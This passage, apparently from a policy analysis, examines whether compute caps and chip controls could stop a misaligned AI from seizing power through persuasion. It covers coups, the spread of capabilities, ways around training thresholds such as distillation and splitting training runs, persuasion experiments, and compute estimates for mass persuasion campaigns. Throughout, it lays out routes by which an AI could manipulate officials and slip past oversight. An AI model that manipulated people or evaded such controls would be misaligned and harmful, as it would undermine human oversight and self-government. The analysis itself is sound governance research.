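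That example also shows where the comparison with mass persuasion fails. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a contest in which a person's influence depends on arms, command and closeness to the center of power. In the model, additional supporters without these add nothing. This result is theoretical, but it fits the Korean case. Millions of devoted chatbot users would help an AI win an election or resist a ban, but they would do little to help it stage a coup.

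Coups are also much easier in some countries than in others. The Institute for Advanced Study counted 29 coups and attempts between 2010 and about 2016, 22 of them in countries near the bottom of the United Nations' development ranking. The strongest predictor in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* is how much influence the military already has in government. Attempts are rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. An AI that took over a poor country in this way would gain a refuge and some money, but would hardly control human affairs.

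Plotters choose their moment, as Capozza points out, so a success rate of one half mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. It doesn't mean that states are easy to seize. Modern plotters also struggle to control what people hear. In Turkey in 2016 they occupied a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's view that civilians hardly matter. An AI adviser would also struggle to control what officers hear if the officers could ask a rival company's model whether the coup had succeeded.

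The largest difference appears after the seizure of power. A general who stages a coup commands the soldiers himself, while an AI that relies on persuasion has to keep persuading the people who command them. Those people may change their minds, quarrel or die, and their successors may feel no loyalty to the AI. Winning elections doesn't remove this difficulty. In a scenario from Forethought, a head of state wins landslides with AI-designed messages but still needs surveillance, selective prosecutions and a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power before he can dissolve the legislature.

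An AI could make its position more secure by having its allies replace soldiers and officials with machines. Forethought's main worry is that machines will let a human ruler govern without anyone's cooperation, and they could do the same for an AI. An AI may be able to seize a state, at least a fragile one, by influencing a few well-placed people, but to keep control permanently it would probably need an automated army and civil service. These would require large numbers of chips. If the AI had won over the US government, that government could supply them. Most other governments would have to import them under an export license.

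## The case that the controls delay every route and close none

A third view is that upstream controls delay dangerous capabilities, whether in persuasion, hacking or weapons, but don't prevent them permanently. Sastry and colleagues suggest near the end of their paper on compute governance that such measures may decide "not whether but when" a capability becomes available. The value of the controls then depends on what people can do during the delay.

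### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from the falling cost of training. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms get more capability from each FLOP. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

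Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each developer train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose models can find serious software flaws once they pass a certain level of ability. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. Some years later a mid-sized firm can afford such a model, and eventually a university group can too. By then the largest company has a better model. Others can prepare during the "critical period" between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people.

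This account assumes that every developer keeps its spending constant, has the same algorithms and uses only models that it trained itself. In practice the leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some methods secret, which lengthens their lead. A developer that publishes its weights ends the critical period at once. The lead also shrinks if a skill has a ceiling, because the leader stops improving while the others catch up. Handwriting recognition reached such a ceiling in the early 2000s, when programs passed 99 percent accuracy. If persuasion has a low ceiling, a cheap model may soon persuade as well as the best-funded one.

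The first misaligned AI capable of takeover will probably come from one of the richest developers, so a control that slows only the developers trailing them doesn't delay it.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP to train today, a worldwide cap limits each training run to *L* FLOP, and better algorithms halve the requirement every *d* months. A legal training run can then produce the capability after *d* × log₂(*C*/*L*) months.

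A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP exceeds the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement by a factor of 100, so its compute requirement must halve about 6.6 times to fit under the cap. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute language models need halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, the capability would stay above the cap for about 56 months. The table also includes the fastest rate that Barnett reports, a 60-fold gain each year.

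| Time for the requirement to halve | Gain per year | Delay if the capability needs 10 times the cap | Delay if it needs 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 months | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Making the cap ten times stricter always adds the same delay, about 28 months at the central rate, but it also restricts many more harmless projects. MIRI's proposed research ban would lengthen every delay in the table.

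A cap set in FLOP also holds back a group for longer than the cost of training does. Kembery cites a think tank's projection that the cost of training a model to a given level will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or by half every six months. This is faster than the fall from better algorithms alone, because chips are getting cheaper too. A group that ignores the law and lacks only money would therefore close a hundredfold gap in about 40 months, instead of the 56 it would take through better algorithms alone.

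### The delay today

No worldwide cap exists, and the delays researchers now measure are much shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best private ones by about four months. In July the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure is specific to persuasion. Many of the followers are well-funded companies that have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' compute and can copy the leaders' ideas and outputs.

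Smaller models are also matching last year's performance. Puri used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions to work out how large a model had to be to reach a given average. For an average of 35 percent, the necessary size fell about tenfold in a year. This was a middling standard, since the best model scored 52 percent. The paper came out in January 2026, but its data probably end around May 2025. Puri also concedes that some developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

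A tenfold drop in size does not necessarily mean a tenfold drop in training compute, because developers often train small models on more text. A model a tenth as large takes just as many FLOP to train if it is trained on ten times as much text. The result is better evidence of how few chips a model needs to run once it has been trained, so it weakens the shutdown argument more than it weakens a training cap.

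### Ways around a training threshold

Developers can also get a stronger model without a training run that crosses the threshold. Ansari describes several methods, drawing partly on work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A company could train a large "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller "student" that stays below. It could also use someone else's model as the teacher. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba did this with Claude. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts that all used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning.

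Learning from that much material takes little compute. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, training a model with 100 billion weights on all the exchanges would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the European threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the developer would need approval for the run, but the run would fall just below the limit on further training of an existing model.

Post-training a model for one skill, such as sales talk, also takes little compute. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally, and so many people do it that regulators could hardly keep track.

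An operator can also improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it reason at length before it replies or by having it write several answers and choosing the best. A model trying to persuade someone could draft ten replies, consider how the person would react to each, and send the most promising. Training compute thresholds don't include this computation.

Finally, a developer could split a large run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. No single provider would see anything unusual, so providers would have to share information to detect the full run. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier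 models.

Most of these methods start from a strong model, which distillation uses as a teacher and post-training adapts. A company that guards its weights and blocks bulk copying of its model's answers can therefore delay its imitators, even if no law limits their training.

### Chinese developers in late 2026

Chinese AI companies now face both kinds of obstacle. American developers are blocking distillation, and the November 2026 rule restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

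*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, describes delays at two Chinese developers. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Safeguards against distillation held it up, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027, about half a year late.

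These accounts are plausible, but they are forecasts by people close to the companies, who may exaggerate or understate the damage. How much the companies relied on distillation is also in dispute. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic, a competitor, attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot has said its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture.

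The two obstacles probably take effect at different speeds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation hurts developers sooner, because they use the copied material in post-training for intermediate releases. Losing rented chips matters more for the large training runs behind a flagship model.

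The companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and has begun to distill Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times. Zhipu released an interim model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If so, scarcity may be pushing Zhipu toward efficiency gains that make a compute limit less effective.

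Over a longer period, the delay depends on how fast China's own chip production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States now has about six times as much AI compute as Chinese firms can use, and that strict enforcement would raise this to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 if it grows fast. A rival whose compute is halved must wait for the training requirement to halve roughly once, which takes about eight months at the central rate in the table. That is close to the delay Moonshot's insider expects, although Rhodium Group compares whole countries rather than single developers.

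None of this has much effect on models already in use. An education entrepreneur quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* says companies building AI into their products have barely noticed the restrictions, because very few of them train their own models. The restrictions would also barely affect someone running a persuasive chatbot on an existing Chinese model.

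The rule could also slow American developers, though only indirectly. According to Rhodium Group, advocates of strict controls, including Anthropic, argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On this argument, the rule gives American companies time to be careful, which is wasted if they use it to extend their lead.

### What extra months are worth on each route

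Defenders of computer systems can use a delay to fix flaws before attackers find them. If a leading company's model finds a flaw in a common program, the company can report it and the program's maker can write a patch. Any machine that installs the patch is then safe from that flaw, whoever discovers it later, but some machines never get the patch, however long the delay. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could also offer tools that detect attacks and respond automatically. Such tools may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which would be dangerous if the tools themselves were misaligned.

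Governments can use the delay to guard against engineered disease by controlling laboratory equipment and requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Screening keeps working after the knowledge has spread, so a delay just long enough to introduce it could protect people for much longer. Medicine is less promising, because a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

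There is no equivalent of a software patch for persuasion. If a company learned that its model could talk most people into handing over their savings, it could publish the arguments that worked, but the model could write new ones for each listener. Puri recommends media literacy training, public education about AI and faster incident reporting, all of which need money and staff before they reach many people. These measures might reduce scams and disinformation, but they would do little against an adviser whose facts are correct and whose advice has been good for years.

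It may be more useful to limit what a persuaded person can hand over. A legislature could require two independent bodies to agree before any AI system controls weapons or public money. An army could make officers confirm unusual orders in person, and a ministry could consult models from competing companies. DNA screening similarly guards a necessary input instead of trying to suppress knowledge, and for an AI that relies on persuasion, that input is other people's authority. Such rules could still help after the delay ends, but governments would probably need years to adopt them, and the officials who apply them could still be persuaded.

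A delay could make takeover by persuasion more likely, because existing models stay in service while governments prepare, and their users may come to trust and depend on them more each month. People may also grow warier with experience, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Defenders also have to notice that the critical period has begun. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Testing whether a model can win over a general in four years may take that long, while a tester can learn in an afternoon whether it can break into a particular server.

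### Using governed chips for defense

Sastry and colleagues would not regulate small-scale computing, so they expect many risky capabilities to spread to ungoverned hardware. They propose using the large, governed data centers to develop defenses before that happens. The leading developers would find a dangerous capability first, share what they know with the government, and use their more powerful models to build defenses before a small group could train a model with the same capability.

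This plan is sensible for software, because more compute lets defenders search more code and engineers can test each patch before they install it. Whether it would work against persuasion depends on how a defensive model is supposed to help.

A defensive model could look for manipulation in people's conversations with other models. Pilz and colleagues write that this protection may require monitoring private communications, and that if a defense is too invasive, governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself. Governments would then need the same caps and licenses that the defense was supposed to make less necessary.

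A defensive model could instead offer a second opinion to anyone who asked. This might work well in a public debate, where a slightly better arguer can win most of the time. Pilz and colleagues give litigation as an example of a contest in which a small advantage brings large rewards. But a judge hears both sides, while a person talking to a trusted companion at home may never ask for the other side, so the defender might not reach that person even with a million copies of its model. If persuasion also turns out to have a low ceiling, the defender's arguments would be no better than the attacker's.

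The plan has a further weakness if the danger is a misaligned model rather than a human propagandist. The defensive model would be among the most capable, and millions of people would rely on it to tell them whom to believe. If that model were itself misaligned, it would be very well placed to manipulate them. Engineers can check a software patch without trusting the model that wrote it, but people who ask a model whether another model is manipulating them have to trust its answer.

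Governed compute would be safer if used for research whose results people can check for themselves. Developers could use it to simulate long relationships between models and users, or to search a model's internal workings for signs that it is steering someone. Researchers could compare the simulations with what happens to volunteers who use an assistant for several years. Those studies would have to start well before a dangerously persuasive model existed, because a lag of four to seven months is too short to finish them.

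## Whether persuasive skill depends on training compute

The case for a training cap assumes that persuasion strong enough to win power takes a lot of compute to learn. No ethical experiment could test this assumption directly. Researchers can study persuasion on a much smaller scale by measuring how far a model shifts a stranger's opinion in one conversation, and whether models trained with more compute shift it further.

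### Larger models

The main evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they paid British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between these participants' final agreement and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 different people.

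The smallest model, which had half a billion weights and took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, moved opinion by 1.2 percentage points (pp). Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that took about 5,000 times as much compute, moved it by 8.7 pp. Across all models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 pp, with a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.13.

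That figure could reflect both scale and post-training, because a company that trains a larger model may also post-train it more carefully. The researchers therefore gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training for ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 percentage points, so scale does seem to help even when post-training is the same.

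Commercial models usually differ in more than training compute. Among models post-trained by their own developers, the gain was 0.32 pp per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This estimate is too uncertain to show that scale has stopped mattering, but other differences between models can easily outweigh it. GPT-3.5 moved opinion by 8.45 pp, the same as a version of GPT-4o that probably took 15 times as much compute to train. xAI's Grok-3 took an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, but did only slightly better than the older of the two GPT-4o versions in the same experiment (9.05 pp against 8.62).

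The gains may also shrink as models grow. Between the smallest model and a related model with 7 billion weights, the effect rose by about 3.1 pp for each tenfold increase in compute. From there to Llama 3.1 405B, it rose by only 1.4 pp per tenfold increase. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a curve fitted the open-weight models better than a straight line, but not by enough to reject the line. If the gains do shrink, persuasion in short conversations may have a low ceiling.

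### Post-training and prompts

OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025. Outsiders believe the two are the same size and differ only in post-training, yet the newer one moved opinion by 3.50 percentage points (pp) more. At 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in training compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same improvement from scale.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
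|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | +1.59 pp |
| Ten times more training compute, open-weight models with the same post-training | +1.83 pp |
| Ten times more training compute, models post-trained by their developers | +0.32 pp (not distinguishable from zero) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp |
| A prompt to argue from facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 pp |
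| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with Llama models | +2.32 pp |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Further training of Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 pp (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 pp |

The GPT-4o comparison supports the claim that persuasion comes from post-training, but not the claim that post-training takes little compute. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions or how much compute the change took. A large company's post-training can use a lot of compute, and a regulator who capped total training compute could count it toward the cap.

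Improving the prompt, on the other hand, takes almost no compute, so a training cap can't prevent it. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, including ones based on storytelling and on appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective simply told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Models with this prompt moved opinion by 10.6 pp on average, against 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that made models produce more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp change in opinion.

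Combining the best model, prompt, post-training and information about the listener had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the stance beforehand. If there is a ceiling on persuasive skill, it is therefore well above what an ordinary commercial model achieved in 2025.

### The large model behind the small one

This study's result for Llama 3.1 8B seems especially bad for compute controls. The model has 8 billion weights and can run on a laptop, yet it became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It improved by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. Training the model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24.

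But a model trained with far more compute chose the small model's replies. At each turn of the conversation, the small model wrote at least 12 candidate replies. A second model, called a reward model, predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations. GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 50 times as much as the small model and 38 times MIRI's limit.

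Summaries of the study tend to leave this out. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), says fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as massive commercial ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, from AISI, the British institute that led the research, credits "persuasion reward modelling" without mentioning which model did the choosing. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models directly, on some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no reliable difference.

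The experiment shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's if something else can recognize them. It did not test a much smaller reward model, which might recognize them nearly as well or fail completely. So it does not show that a developer under a strict compute cap could match GPT-4o.

A cap adopted now would also come too late to stop people from building large reward models. Llama 3.1 405B took about as much compute to train as GPT-4o, and anyone can download it. If the conversations averaged 3,000 tokens, fine-tuning it with one pass through all 56,283 of them would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4 percent of the amount that requires approval under MIRI's draft. Collecting the conversations would be harder, because someone has to measure each listener's opinion before and after.

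There is some evidence that a small model can become more persuasive without a large one choosing its words. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that rarely refused requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites to remove the remaining refusals, then on a collection of persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, texts the model wrote after both stages changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts it wrote after only the first. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments, did not increase the effect.

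These results are nearly the reverse of those in the British study, where copying successful examples failed and selecting among replies worked. The designs differ a good deal, since the American participants read finished texts and the British participants held conversations. In the American experiment, GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, which is puzzling because a single message from GPT-4o moved British readers by 6.1 percentage points. The American study averaged fewer than 200 people per group, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive a small model can become on its own.

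Making a small model more willing to persuade takes little compute. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, used one graphics chip to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 arguments about harmless subjects. The model then argued for conspiracy theories in 59 percent of test cases, up from 23 percent, although nobody had instructed it to persuade. The researchers measured only whether the model tried to persuade, and the users were simulated, so the result doesn't show how skilled it was.

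### What a training cap would take away

The British figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive skill a compute cap would remove. xAI used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which is 460 times MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24, or about 2.66 tenfold steps above it. At 1.59 percentage points per step, the cap would have lowered Grok-3's persuasiveness by about 4.2 percentage points, with a range of 2.9 to 5.7 because the slope is uncertain.

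Hackenburg and colleagues take 10.6 pp as the persuasive effect of a typical frontier model of the time, so a model trained at MIRI's limit would keep about three fifths of it. Capping training at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reduce the effect by only 2.7 pp. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would not reduce it at all, because Grok-3 is already below that limit. If the slope for commercially post-trained models is the right one, even MIRI's limit would reduce the effect by only about 0.9 pp, and this estimate is so uncertain that the effect could instead increase.

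How much the loss matters depends on whom the AI needs to persuade. An AI that wants to shift an election could make up for a weaker effect by talking to about two thirds more people, but that wouldn't help an AI that needs the support of one particular general. Better prompts and post-training could also offset the loss, although a rival with a larger model could use the same methods and stay ahead.

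A small loss of ability could stop a model from hacking a well-defended server at all, because the attack fails unless the model finds a flaw. A slightly less persuasive model still changes many people's minds, so a cap on training compute affects ordinary persuasion more gradually than it affects tasks that a model either completes or fails.

This slope may not hold for future models. Only two of the models in the study probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and both figures are estimates by outsiders. The researchers also counted only the compute used in a model's initial training on text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. This could improve persuasion in ways the slope doesn't capture.

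The slope also cannot predict an ability that none of the tested models had, such as planning a campaign of influence over years. The gains could stop, too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, according to some theories of communication, there is a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

Newer models have since been tested against much stronger human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with humans in 18,978 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

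The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a stance, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of humans. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They included more facts in their messages afterward, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 percentage points more than they did.

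Across those two experiments, the AI models moved opinion by 13.9 pp on average, compared with 11.8 pp for the best unaided model in the 2025 study, the March version of GPT-4o. This may overstate the progress. The new conversations always used the fact-heavy prompt, unlike those in the earlier average, and were longer, with a median of 14 minutes. The debaters had also picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and the new average also included a version of GPT-4o. The rise therefore can't be attributed to additional training compute, though it weakens the idea that persuasion had reached its limit in 2025.

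Most of the AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

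The researchers changed the speed and length of the replies together, so it is unclear which mattered more. A limit on training would not directly restrict speed or length. How fast a model writes depends on its size and the chips it runs on, and a small model usually writes faster than a large one on the same hardware. A deployer could slow the replies down, but that would be a limit on deployment.

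Speed is only part of the explanation, however. Llama 3.1 8B can also write quickly, but without a reward model it moved people by less than 6 percentage points in the 2025 experiments. A model also needs relevant things to say. Even the slowed-down AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, but all the models in that condition came from leading developers, so the result doesn't show that a small model would also have tied.

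The AI was also better at getting people to donate money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, but the canvassers normally work face to face, and here they had to type.

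The transcripts could help someone train a more persuasive model, because the researchers know how much each conversation changed the listener's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 of them, under a policy of the AI Security Institute, which funded the work. Restricting such data may be a useful control that doesn't involve chips, but it does little to limit a company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people, since the company can collect its own data.

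### How long the effect lasts

Most of the opinion change in these experiments was temporary. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 percentage points in each of two rounds of conversations, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. A written message had a smaller initial effect, 6.1 points, but it faded less. After a month, the effect was 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation.

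The 2026 researchers waited longer, contacting participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the original conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the opinion experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversation, when participants received another £1 that they could donate.

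An AI that needs followers for years would have to talk to them repeatedly. If each monthly conversation added 9 percentage points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift lasted until the next one, the total would level off at about 15 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. A listener who had heard all the arguments might stop responding, while one who had come to trust the AI might respond more.

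Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Some of their participants returned, but within each experiment every new conversation was on a different issue. As they point out, all their persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading, whereas an AI adviser that someone has used for years would not be.

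### From opinions to allies

Other studies give reasons for caution about even the short-term effects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger British study found that conversation had an advantage of 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points, and it is probably the better guide on that point. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that a model's persuasiveness "cannot be taken for granted" and depends on how people use it, though it suggests that conversation may work better than single messages.

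A model's persuasiveness depends on its reputation as well as its skill. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that the model was biased against their political party. This warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less effective at correcting the misconception, so most of the effect remained. A rival politician or a competing AI company could give such a warning without restricting anyone's compute, but it might not work on people who had relied on the model for years.

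All of these experiments took place in surveys. The British participants were paid, had agreed to take part, and were expected to say at least a few words about politics. AISI doubts that many people would choose to hold long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI. This is a serious problem for a propagandist who has to find an audience, but less so for a popular assistant whose users already bring it their questions.

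The larger gap is between agreeing with an opinion and helping an AI take power. A participant who moved from 40 to 54 on a question about housing had not committed to doing anything, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The experiments did not test whether a model could recruit someone to break a rule, keep a secret or stay loyal when others objected. They also gave each model a listener, a subject and a goal. An AI attempting a takeover would have to choose these itself, which may take more training than arguing does.

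Accuracy may be another reason long-term influence needs more training. In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, 62 percent of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The inaccuracy hardly matters in a single conversation, since participants in the 2026 study were almost completely unable to tell whether a persuader was making false claims.

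Accuracy would matter more over several years, because a ministry that acted on false figures would eventually see the results. Among the open-weight models with identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate, so a cap on training compute might weaken an AI that advises a ministry for years more than one that only has to win a debate. But this pattern did not hold among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B, although GPT-4.5 took roughly 280 times as much compute to train.

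## What a campaign costs to run on each route

A cap on training cannot restrain a model that has already been trained. A regulator would have to limit the chips that run it, which works only if the model needs more chips than its operator can get. Arguing with a voter, attacking a network and advising a laboratory all require a model to produce tokens, so token counts from recent experiments allow a rough comparison of how much computing each route needs.

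### A million persuasive conversations

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI replies averaged 294 words and conversations lasted about 6.5 turns, each made up of one participant message and one AI reply. The AI therefore wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or roughly 2,500 tokens. The researchers did not publish how much compute this took, so the estimates below are calculated from their averages, using the rule of thumb of two FLOP per weight for each token.

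A model with 8 billion weights uses 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which comes to 4 × 10^13 FLOP per conversation and 4 × 10^19 FLOP for a million conversations. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many weights, so it uses about 50 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP for a million conversations.

The 2025 method of Hackenburg and colleagues takes far more compute. A small model generated at least 12 candidates for each reply, and a reward model built on GPT-4o chose among them. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o, so this estimate assumes 405 billion weights, because Llama 3.1 405B took about as much compute to train. Twelve candidates for every reply come to 30,000 tokens per conversation. Generating them with the small model takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, and processing them with the reward model takes 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is 98 percent of the total.

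Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Chips usually run far below their peak when they generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. The table uses an assumed speed of 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the B200, or 9 percent of its peak, and the same percentage for the older H100. The American licensing rule begins to apply to clusters of about 330 B200s, and MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

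| Setup | FLOP per conversation | FLOP for a million | Time on one B200 | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 330 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion weights | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^19 | 2.3 days | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Model with 405 billion weights | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^21 | 117 days | 17 days | 8.5 hours |
| Small model, 12 candidates, large reward model | 2.5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.9 years | 6.7 months | 4.4 days |

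These figures leave out most of the text the model has to read. If the operator stores the results of earlier processing, the model reads only its instructions and each new message, which adds little. If the model rereads the whole conversation before every reply, it processes about 7,000 more tokens, and every figure in the table roughly quadruples. If the model generated ten tokens of private reasoning for each token it sent, the figures would be about eleven times as high.

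Even with such additions, the totals are small compared with the legal thresholds. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts only training, so it does not apply to conversations, but it is 400 times the largest total in the table and 250,000 times the smallest. The American threshold does limit the compute used to run models, but a customer could stay just below it and still finish any of the three campaigns within five days. With the 405-billion-weight model, such a customer could hold about 2.8 million conversations a day.

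The selection method is inefficient for anyone short of chips, because the small model and its large judge together use about 12 times as much compute as the large model would use to write the replies itself. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people with limited computing resources could use this technique to deploy highly persuasive systems. That is plausible for a thousand conversations, which would take one B200 less than two days, but a million would occupy the 16 H100s for more than half a year.

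A takeover may depend on reaching far fewer people. Talking to 1,000 officials every day with the 405-billion-weight model would take about an eighth of one B200's working time, but the model doesn't fit on one chip. Its weights fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a B200 holds roughly 190. The operator would therefore need about five chips to talk to even one official, and those five could serve all 1,000 with plenty of time to spare. A regulator who wanted to prevent this by limiting hardware would have to keep everyone below five chips.

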